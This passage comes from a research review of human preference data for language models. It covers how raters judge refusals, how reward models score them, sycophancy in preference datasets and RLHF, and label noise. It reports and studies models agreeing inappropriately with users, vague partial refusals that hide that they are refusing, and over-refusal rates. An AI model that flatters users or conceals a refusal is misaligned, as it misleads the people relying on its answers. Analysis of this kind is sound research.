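If the effects of refusing and of brevity simply add up, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a one-line refusal roughly a 53% chance of beating a detailed answer to a harmful request. The refusal would gain about 0.71 in score for refusing and lose about 0.58 for its brevity. This is only an illustration, because Movva and colleagues estimated the effects separately, the effects may overlap, and some of the brief replies were probably not refusals. Still, annotators who have to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness together seem to want more than a one-line refusal.

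### Why refusals lose on Arena

Refusing has the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. A response that refuses wins only about 34% of the time. To check whether this was mostly annoyance at unnecessary refusals, the researchers looked at the pairs in which the feature was strongest. There, one model had usually been right to refuse a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

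The examples in the paper are mostly requests for sexual or grotesque fiction. One is for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers, which some readers would consider ordinary horror. Another led to a story about a woman's attraction to her dog. These examples are good evidence that voters reward material some models refuse to write, but weaker evidence about how voters treat requests for help with real crimes, which may be rarer on the site.

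Voters also seem to like sexual content for its own sake. Responses that avoided it lost 14 points, and this effect remained after the researchers removed every pair in which either model explicitly refused. Those pairs made up 8.8% of the data, but the refusal feature distinguished the two responses in 16% of pairs, so it must include many replies that stop short of explicit refusal, such as ones that sidestep part of the request.

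Three differences between Arena and HH-RLHF could account for the reversal. One is who wrote the prompt and why. An Arena visitor who asks for a violent story presumably wants to read it, so a refusal leaves them with nothing, whereas an HH-RLHF red-teaming worker who asks how to rob a bank has no use for the answer. PKU-SafeRLHF differs from both because language models wrote most of its prompts and the annotators had no personal stake in the answers.

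The judges differ too. Anthropic and the Peking University researchers paid people to judge responses for a safety project, and those people knew that it focused on harm. Arena's voters are volunteers without guidelines, and some may visit to see what a model will say. Payment alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because PRISM's participants were also paid and strongly preferred an informative answer to a refusal or a brief acknowledgement. Their questions were mostly controversial rather than dangerous, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that paid people don't generally like being refused.

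The question people were asked probably matters most. Arena asks visitors which response they prefer, while Anthropic asked which was more harmful. People tended to click the response that complied with the request in both cases, but HH-RLHF lists that response as rejected and Arena's data lists it as chosen. A developer who trains on both datasets will therefore have opposite labels for much the same behaviour.

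Researchers could test this explanation with PKU-SafeRLHF, because its annotators also judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same pairs. The test would compare how often refusals win under each judgement. The prompts, responses and annotators would be the same, so any difference would come from the question the annotators were answering.

Because of this reversal, a reward model trained on Arena's votes may learn to prefer unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues tried relabelling some of the votes to prevent this. However, not every vote against a refusal is an error. Visitors were answering the question the site put to them, and some of the refusals they rejected were probably unnecessary.

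### How people judge different refusals

A refusal can be curt or come with a reason, and it can send the user elsewhere. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran an experiment to find out which kinds people mind least. They distinguished five ways of responding. The replies in this table are imaginary answers to someone who asks how people open a lock without its key:

| Response | Example | How participants reacted |
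|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | Worst overall |
| Refusal with an explanation | Declines because burglars could use the same method | Better than a direct refusal, especially for transparency |
| Redirection | Declines but explains how to find a locksmith | Slightly worse than an explanation |
| Partial compliance | Describes in general terms how a lock works, without giving a method or saying that anything is missing | Best of the four refusals |
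| Full compliance | Gives complete instructions | Best overall |

The researchers needed requests that could be innocent or malicious depending on the person's reason for asking. In one, a user asks for classic jokes, either to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to turn them into something offensive. GPT-4o wrote candidate requests and motives. The researchers kept those whose motives GPT-4o and at least five of six human annotators judged to be innocent or malicious as intended, then picked 20 requests about offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

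The study had 480 participants in the United States. Each participant made two requests to each of four chatbots, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious motive. Each chatbot fully complied with one request and gave some kind of refusal to the other. For some participants, it refused the malicious request, and for others, the innocent one. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Each participant saw each kind of refusal once, so the study has 480 ratings of each kind of refusal and 3,840 ratings in all.

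Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and ethical appropriateness. All four kinds of refusal scored worse than full compliance. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. The motive participants were given made almost no difference overall, although those given a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those given an innocent one.

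These results fit the idea that the question raters are asked matters more than who the raters are. The participants were paid, and the requests weren't their own, yet they preferred compliance when asked to rate replies from the user's point of view. Even their ethical judgements depended mostly on the reply they had received. Their ratings of how well each reply matched their expectations explained more of the variation in their other ratings than anything else did. That is less informative than it sounds, since someone who is pleased with a reply will probably say it matched their expectations.

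The preference for compliance doesn't show that people want models to help with harm. The requests sounded innocent, and the researchers had checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. Participants given a malicious motive rated a list of harmless jokes while pretending they wanted to misuse it. The researchers couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, and if many didn't, the motive would appear to make little difference.

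Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into writing thoughtful refusals than into detecting what users intend. The experiment supports the first half of this advice better than the second, because it measured how users felt but not harm. If a general explanation of locks satisfies a burglar and a locked-out householder equally, that is a good reason to give it when the model can't tell them apart. But developers don't need to satisfy burglars, and equal satisfaction shows little about the value of telling the two apart.

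Partial compliance also raises a problem of honesty, because the researchers define it as a reply that is deliberately vague or incomplete and doesn't admit to refusing. A householder could read the general account of locks and conclude that the model knows nothing more. Anthropic told its helpfulness workers to prefer a model that admits its limits, so they might reasonably have marked such a reply down. The study didn't include a reply that gives the same general information but says openly that it leaves out the method, so its results don't show how much of the appeal of partial compliance depends on hiding the refusal.

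### How reward models score refusals

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, score the five kinds of reply. Because each model scores on its own scale, they standardised the scores within each model. They used their own innocent-sounding requests and 440 requests from CASE-Bench, a test set whose requests sound harmful but can be harmless in context.

People liked partial compliance best of the four kinds of refusal, but the reward models often scored it lowest. Several ranked a direct refusal first when the user had a malicious motive. For innocent-sounding requests, most reward models favoured full or partial compliance until the researchers added a malicious motive, then switched to refusals with or without an explanation. For harmful-sounding requests, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it much lower.

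Partial compliance may score low because it can lose in both kinds of comparison. A vague reply may lose on helpfulness because it looks like deflection, and on harmlessness because it engages with the request and so may look worse than a clear refusal. A reward model trained on both kinds of data could learn to give it a low score. This is only a guess, because the study didn't trace the scores back to the training data.

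Replies from nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, were largely consistent with these scores. Partial compliance was the least common kind of refusal when the user had a malicious motive. The GPT-4 models used direct refusals most, and Claude tended to redirect.

### How newer models word their refusals

A larger study, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 models released up to early 2026, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful prompts. The models declined in 77% of cases and complied fully or partly in 21%. Safety filters blocked the remaining 2%. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

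The researchers classified each refusal by the reason the model gave:

| Reason given | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules don't allow it | 6% |
| The model isn't able to do it | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did the classifying. On 77 refusals that people had also labelled, it gave the same reason as they did 94% of the time.

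Few of these refusals resemble the confused replies that won many comparisons in HH-RLHF. They rarely claimed that the model was unable to help, and 90% stated outright that it wouldn't do what the user had asked. The refusals without a reason came mostly from older models. GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason 92% of the time, while 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's gave an ethical reason.

Newer models have moved away from the bare refusals that Zheng and colleagues' participants disliked most. In 39% of refusals, the model gave some safer information or help, and in 55% it offered to help with something else. The 39% figure is rougher because GPT-5.5 was noticeably less reliable at recognising safer help. Partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it is probably still rare, because it requires the model not to say that it is refusing.

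It is less clear whether users will like the new reasons. Li and colleagues draw on politeness research, which treats any refusal as a small threat to the other person's self-image. People usually soften refusals with an apology, hesitation or an excuse. The models in the study never hedged, and they gave an explanation before refusing only 3% of the time. The OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%.

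Refusing for an ethical reason, such as "that would be wrong", also blames the user for asking, whereas "my rules don't allow that" only cites a policy. Li and colleagues worry that this blame will shame or provoke people, but they studied only the wording and didn't ask users. Zheng and colleagues asked users and found that an explanation helped, but they didn't compare moral explanations with neutral ones. HH-RLHF annotators slightly preferred responses with some emotion or moral judgement, which suggests that they don't always mind being judged, although they weren't sincerely asking for help with a crime.

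The concern is most serious for requests about suicide and self-harm. Models showed more sympathy there than elsewhere, but about 40% of their refusals still described the request as wrong, whereas clinical guidance recommends being non-judgemental. Sympathy can also be misplaced. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were thinking about harming others. That may be good advice for someone in crisis, but a novelist researching a scene could easily take it as an accusation.

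## Whether annotators reward agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is an easy way to avoid giving offence, and it is often right. A good response agrees with a user who says that a wool jumper needs cool water. But boiling water will ruin the jumper, so agreeing with a user who says it is safest is sycophancy, which means validating what a user says when the user needs correction or qualification.

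If annotators reward sycophancy, training on their choices could teach models to flatter people. It is hard to tell whether they do, because annotators who reward agreement only when it is warranted will also tend to choose the more agreeable response.

### The regression behind the claim

The claim that preference data teaches sycophancy rests largely on a regression that Sharma and colleagues ran on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. Two of the features recorded which response agreed better with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, one for those the user had stated and the other for those the user had only implied. The regression couldn't reliably separate the two effects, so the researchers combined them.

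The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each feature has little effect and is as likely to help as to hurt, then adjusted that assumption to fit the choices. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, but it raised a response's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56% at most. It remained one of the strongest predictors when the researchers left out part of the data or other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better.

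Annotators also rewarded truthfulness. Agreeing with a user's false belief makes a response more likely to be preferred, but the falsehood makes it less likely, so the regression doesn't show that annotators prefer such a response to a correction.

The agreement features also don't separate sycophancy from ordinary help. If a user who says they are vegetarian asks for a recipe, a lentil curry matches their preferences better than a beef stew does, and an annotator has good reason to choose it.

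Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by having crowdworkers compare two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the misconception and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The misconceptions weren't their own, so they had no self-image to protect. When they chose the false answer, it was more likely because they found it fluent and persuasive. They couldn't look anything up, and the sycophantic answers were unusually good because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

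### Personal advice

Many conversations have no correct answer, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked at whether responses protect the user's self-image, the same idea from politeness research that Li and colleagues applied to refusals. They found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 in UltraFeedback. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and the preferred ones offered emotional validation and used indirect language significantly more often. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest ways of coping with the situation instead of changing it.

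The final version of the study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 1,445 advice requests and added 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF:

| Behaviour | Advice, preferred | Advice, other | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

Of the three behaviors, accepting the user's framing is the closest to sycophancy as defined above, because it leaves a doubtful premise unchallenged, and annotators showed no preference for it. Reassurance and gentle wording are often just good manners. A response can give advice gently and still answer the question, so the result for indirectness does not necessarily contradict the 14-point penalty for deflection that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

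The differences are also small compared with the gap between finished models and people. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models offered emotional validation in 72% of their responses to advice requests, compared with 22% for people. A 5-point gap between preferred and other responses could explain that difference only if training greatly amplified it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people like validation, from two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In the other, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both experiments, participants rated the validating replies about 9% higher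 for quality. After validating replies, they also trusted the model more, were 13% more willing to use it again, felt more certain that they were right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

These participants were judging replies about their own behaviour, or imagining that they were. Arena voters may also be judging replies about themselves, but annotators paid to judge a stranger's conversation are not.

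The live experiment also made a rather lopsided comparison. Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People rated the validating chatbot about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. They might have rated a chatbot that weighed both sides just as highly.

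### Checking whether the user was right

None of these analyses of preference data separates agreement with a correct claim from agreement with a mistaken one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) makes this distinction using a language model as a grader. The grader first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It uses both labels to determine whether the response agreed when it shouldn't have. The grader matched people's judgements on about 92% of 398 test examples.

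One of the paper's examples shows why the grader looks at each claim separately. A user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter developed breathing problems, and the user now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings with fake reviews from several accounts. The user deserves sympathy but not encouragement to post the reviews.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment, where each choice among four responses yields up to three pairs. The margin in this table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

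| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable response's win rate, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, about as often as a response with headings and lists beats one without them on Arena. These rates aren't adjusted for length or quality, so some of the advantage may come from other features of the agreeable responses.

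Grading with two other language models also gave positive margins in all three datasets. However, any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54–61% of pairs. Random grading errors tend to pull a margin toward zero, so the real preferences may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

When the grader judged that only one response in a pair agreed with the user inappropriately, that response won 55% of the time on Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. When only one strongly challenged a claim the grader considered valid, it won 26%, 41% and 39% of the time, respectively. Annotators seem to tolerate unwarranted agreement and, reasonably, to dislike unwarranted disagreement.

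Annotators also had limited opportunities to reward a correction. The main grader flagged inappropriate agreement in 42% of a large sample of responses from Arena and HH-RLHF. The two responses in a pair seldom differed on this, so both must have agreed inappropriately in roughly a third of pairs. In those pairs, an annotator who wanted the model to push back had no suitable response to choose. The other two graders flagged fewer responses (31–32%), so the true share of such pairs may be lower.

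### Where agreement wins

The margins vary a good deal with the kind of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
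| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

In HH-RLHF, agreement has its largest advantage when the user is right, and only a small one when the user makes an invalid claim about morals or relationships, such as that reading a partner's messages is fine because couples have no right to privacy. On Arena, agreement has its largest advantage in the table when the user makes this kind of invalid claim. A visitor who has just defended reading a partner's messages may not like a reply that takes the partner's side.

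Users' preference for agreement also depends on their attitude. When Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, they slightly preferred the less agreeable response (a margin of −3.5). When they made unverifiable claims and seemed to want validation, they preferred the more agreeable one (+17.2). This suggests that Arena voters reward agreement partly because some of them are looking for it.

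High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. On Arena, the margin rose from +7.8 when wrongly agreeing would do little harm to +16.3 when it could do serious harm. In HH-RLHF, it fell from +12.5 to +2.9, possibly because many of the high-stakes claims came from red-teaming conversations, where the chosen response is the less harmful one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators paid more attention to values when judging responses. The responses probably matter too. The request for diverse values may have made them differ more in what they recommended than in how much they agreed with the user. That would explain the many ties, but not why agreement had so little advantage in the remaining pairs.

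The results do not establish that Community Alignment's annotators are immune to flattery. Among those in the United States, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1. The negative figures in the table are also uncertain, because results were reported for any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons and half of them tied, chance alone could move a margin by about 14 points either way. The −2.3 for invalid moral claims is therefore compatible with no preference, whereas Arena's +23.4 is hard to attribute to chance.

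### How sound choices can teach sycophancy

Preference data could teach a model to agree too readily even if annotators never rewarded a false claim. Suppose that each pair in a dataset has one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and that the user is right in 80% of the pairs. Perfect annotators would choose the agreeing response in that 80% and the disagreeing response in the other 20%.

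A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones can learn only that annotators chose agreement 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit scores agreement higher than disagreement by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The model applies the same margin to false claims, so it predicts that annotators will choose agreement 80% of the time in cases where they never did. If half of the claims had been false, the margin would have been zero.

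A real reward model encodes many facts, so it should learn to reward correction of obvious errors and to favor agreement when it is uncertain. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested roughly fit this pattern. It usually scored a well-explained correction above a sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Persuasive writing could also have produced these results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, but they didn't train a model to test this.

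### Human choices and other causes

As with length, a weak preference for agreement in the data can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of change depends on whether the starting model's more agreeable responses tend to get higher reward-model scores. If they do, training makes the model more agreeable.

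The formula for RLHF's best solution shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.36 higher than disagreement, enough to win 59% of comparisons. With the penalty weight β at 1, the best solution agrees 38% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time. The annotators' preference is the same in both cases, and the difference comes from β, which the developer chooses. Actual training usually stops well short of this solution.

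Measurements of real training show much less amplification. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured became less common. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2, which was already sycophantic, became more likely to praise an argument because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

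In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of training. They tested whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. Before training on preference pairs, models that had learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average change across all nine works out to about 0.3 points.

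The preference pairs leaned toward sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of internal model activity associated with sycophantic answers, and chosen responses activated it more than rejected ones in all three families. But the imitation stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage, and the datasets that activated the pattern most were all from the imitation stage.

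*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which "alignment tuning" increased sycophancy. That finding need not conflict with these results if the term includes both imitation and preference training.

Human choices may still have contributed indirectly. Much of the imitation data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have copied habits that annotators once rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't trace this.

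Automated judges are another possible cause, because many developers now use language models to score responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They never asked for sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony called for the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

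They then trained a small Llama model on each set of rules, and on an opposite set that played down the same value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first kind of rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rules. This gap of 2.95 percentage points had grown throughout training. Training with a neutral judge resulted in a rate of 37.9%. The effect is modest, considering that the researchers had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

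Personalization, which involves no training, had a larger effect. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were written to elicit agreement, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

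The +10.6 for HH-RLHF measures which of two existing responses people picked, while the 2.95 and 6.97 measure how often models agreed when they shouldn't have, so comparing them can't show that human choices matter most. The nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues come closest to a common scale. They suggest that preference training adds little to sycophancy in small open models, although a developer who trained harder on Arena's votes might get a different result.

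## Checking how reliable the choices are

Every win rate so far treats the recorded choice as the annotator's real preference, but some recorded choices are mistakes. An annotator may misread a response, click the wrong button or stop paying attention near the end of a long session. Label noise means recorded choices that differ from what the same person would have chosen on careful judgement. Preferences have no answer key, so researchers look for noise by comparing choices with other choices:

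| Check | What researchers compare | What a poor result can mean | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Different people's choices on the same pair | Slips, or different tastes | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Retest | One person's choices on the same pair at different times | Slips, or a weak preference | Mistakes that the person repeats |
| Similar prompts | One person's judgements of nearly identical material | Weak preferences, or sensitivity to wording | An unusual but consistent reading of the question |
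| Similar records | Choices in similar pairs, whoever made them | Wrong labels, different tastes or different questions | Mistakes that run through all the similar pairs |

### Agreement between annotators

Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 HH-RLHF test pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The reward model did several points worse on this sample than on the full test set, so the sample may have been harder than most. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although Anthropic had fine-tuned it to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Training on many workers' choices may have averaged out some of their individual mistakes.

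To see how much error 63% could represent, suppose that every pair has a right answer and each person misses it with probability e, independently of everyone else. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If researchers and workers each got 25% of the pairs wrong, independently of each other, they would agree on 62.5% of them, which is close to the observed rate. But the observed rate could also arise if nobody made a mistake and the two groups wanted different things in 37% of the pairs. We can't distinguish these explanations from the agreement rate alone.

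High agreement doesn't prove that the choices are good either, because a confident false answer can fool every annotator. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that shared working conditions could have a similar effect. Annotators who spend weeks under the same strain might all start to favor more comforting replies, for example. Their choices would still pass an agreement check, and collecting more of them wouldn't average the shift away. The hypothesis comes with a plan for testing it, but nobody has yet measured the effect in preference data.

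### Asking the same person again

A retest has the same people judge the same comparisons again, which removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest in its study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about a user. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden.

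They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had originally called it "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". By the formula above, random slips in 20% of choices would produce the overall 68%.

The conditions should have favoured consistency. The participants had written the questions themselves, the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, and three days is short enough to remember some of the answers. But the scale included "about the same", so a move from a slight preference to a tie probably counted as a change of mind. The sample is also so small that, with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. The range would be wider if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others.

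Results were still worst for weak preferences, as in Meta's data, where the reward model did little better than chance on the weakest ones. For this reason, the memory study tested its reward model only on pairs where one response was rated "much better", which made the labels more reliable but the test easier.

### Similar prompts, different scores

In most preference datasets, no one sees the same pair twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead looked for cases where one person happened to judge nearly identical material. They found 683 such cases in PRISM, where participants scored responses on a hidden scale of 1 to 100. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as a conflict.

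The median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own similar cases, but only 136 of all 683 cases (19.9%) conflicted. Both figures can be true if a few annotators contributed many consistent cases. The reported average gap of 23.7 points doesn't settle which rate is more typical. If only 19.9% of the cases conflicted, those cases would need an average gap of around 60 points to produce the 23.7-point average. In the 44 conflicts where the prompt, response and model were identical, the average gap was only 35 points. One of these figures may therefore cover a different set of cases.

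Those 44 conflicts are the most striking evidence. One participant wrote "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the conflicts by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Share of the 44 conflicts | Example |
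|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 57% | The greeting |
| A preference made up on the spot | 32% | The role model, where neutrality can look balanced or evasive |
| A failure of the rating process | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 2% | A political opinion the model agreed with, scored 63 and 85 |

Survey researchers have known about the first of these for decades. In 1964, Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political questions months apart, because they had no opinion but answered anyway.

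Participants who give conflicting scores may still make consistent choices, though. PRISM's participants scored responses side by side, so they might reasonably give a greeting 100 next to three clumsy ones and 50 next to three equally good ones. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for the same response, but apparently didn't match the other responses shown with it. A participant's scores could vary between conversations while their ranking of the responses stayed the same, and a reward model trained on pairs learns only from the ranking.

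They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

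Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and that leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness, whereas random errors would raise harm ratings as often as lower them. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent, so developers can't fix the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

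### Contradictions between similar records

Researchers can no longer consult the workers who labelled HH-RLHF, but they can check whether its labels contradict each other. For example, if workers preferred a refusal in one pair about reading a neighbour's email and hacking advice in another such pair, one of the labels may be wrong.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched all 160,800 training pairs for such cases. For each pair, they found the 15 other pairs with the most similar prompts. A 9-billion-parameter language model then estimated how likely the recorded choice was, first with no example and then with one of the similar pairs and its recorded choice as an example. If a pair breaks a consistent pattern among the similar pairs, the examples make its recorded choice look less likely.

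The researchers flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual shifts, about 5% of the data. These included choices that looked normal until the model had seen similar ones, and choices that looked very unlikely from the start. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases.

Gemini marked the flagged pair itself as mislabeled in 32.4% of cases, but the flagged pairs were the most suspicious in the dataset. In the same comparison on randomly chosen pairs, the rate was 14.9%, which is closer to an estimate of how many HH-RLHF labels a language model would mark as wrong. The confirmed errors included unhelpful evasions labeled as preferred and harmful instructions preferred over a safe refusal.

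Some of these contradictions may not be errors, because the search seems to have covered both halves of HH-RLHF together, and annotators answered opposite questions in the two halves. The halves share few topics, though, so this probably explains only a minority of cases.

Gemini can also be wrong. Song and colleagues repeated the audit on the test set and had models from Meta and Anthropic check Gemini's verdicts. Each pair of models agreed on 60–68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. The pairwise rates are similar to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. But the models had more than two verdicts to choose from, so the same percentage reflects somewhat better agreement. Gemini flagged 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38 of them.

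The researchers found some independent support by training a model on the whole dataset with DPO. The trained model favoured the recorded choice in 71% of a sample of clean pairs but in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, so it usually disagreed with the contradictory labels even though it had been trained on them. Those labels therefore conflict with most of the dataset, although that doesn't show that the rest of the dataset is right.

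The method also found errors in HelpSteer2, where annotators rated each response separately. Among 70 suspicious pairings of a top-rated response with a similar but low-rated one, Gemini judged that 18 had the same flaw in both responses, such as invented citations or a wrong date, compared with four in a random sample of 70 pairings.

### How much noise HH-RLHF can contain

Random noise makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose annotators truly prefer lists to prose 70% of the time, and then 25% of all labels flip at random. Lists keep three-quarters of their 70 wins in every 100 comparisons and gain a quarter of the 30 losses:

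0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, a true preference of 70% shows up as 60%. In general, flipping a share e of the labels multiplies a win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so flipping 25% halves it. In HH-RLHF, refusals won only about 57% of comparisons against responses that went along with a violent or illegal request, which looked surprisingly low. If 25% of those labels were flipped, the win rate without the noise would be about 64%.

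Random flips can't reverse a preference unless they affect more than half of the labels, so a large enough dataset can still show which response people favour. But if flips halve the preference's distance from an even split, measuring that distance with the same relative precision takes about four times as many pairs.

Noise also limits how accurate any model can appear. If 25% of the labels were flipped, a model that perfectly predicted people's true choices would score only 75%, because it would disagree with every flipped label. Researchers can use this limit to test claims about how noisy a dataset is.

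One such claim is very high. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated that 39% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts. They applied it to five datasets:

| Dataset | Labels checked | Flagged as noisy | What the original data recorded |
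|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.4% | Severity of harm in each response, among other things |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.6% | A rating of each response |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.1% | A rating of each response, by a language model |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 39.0% | A choice between two responses |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 355,456 | 47.8% | Votes that rank one response above another |

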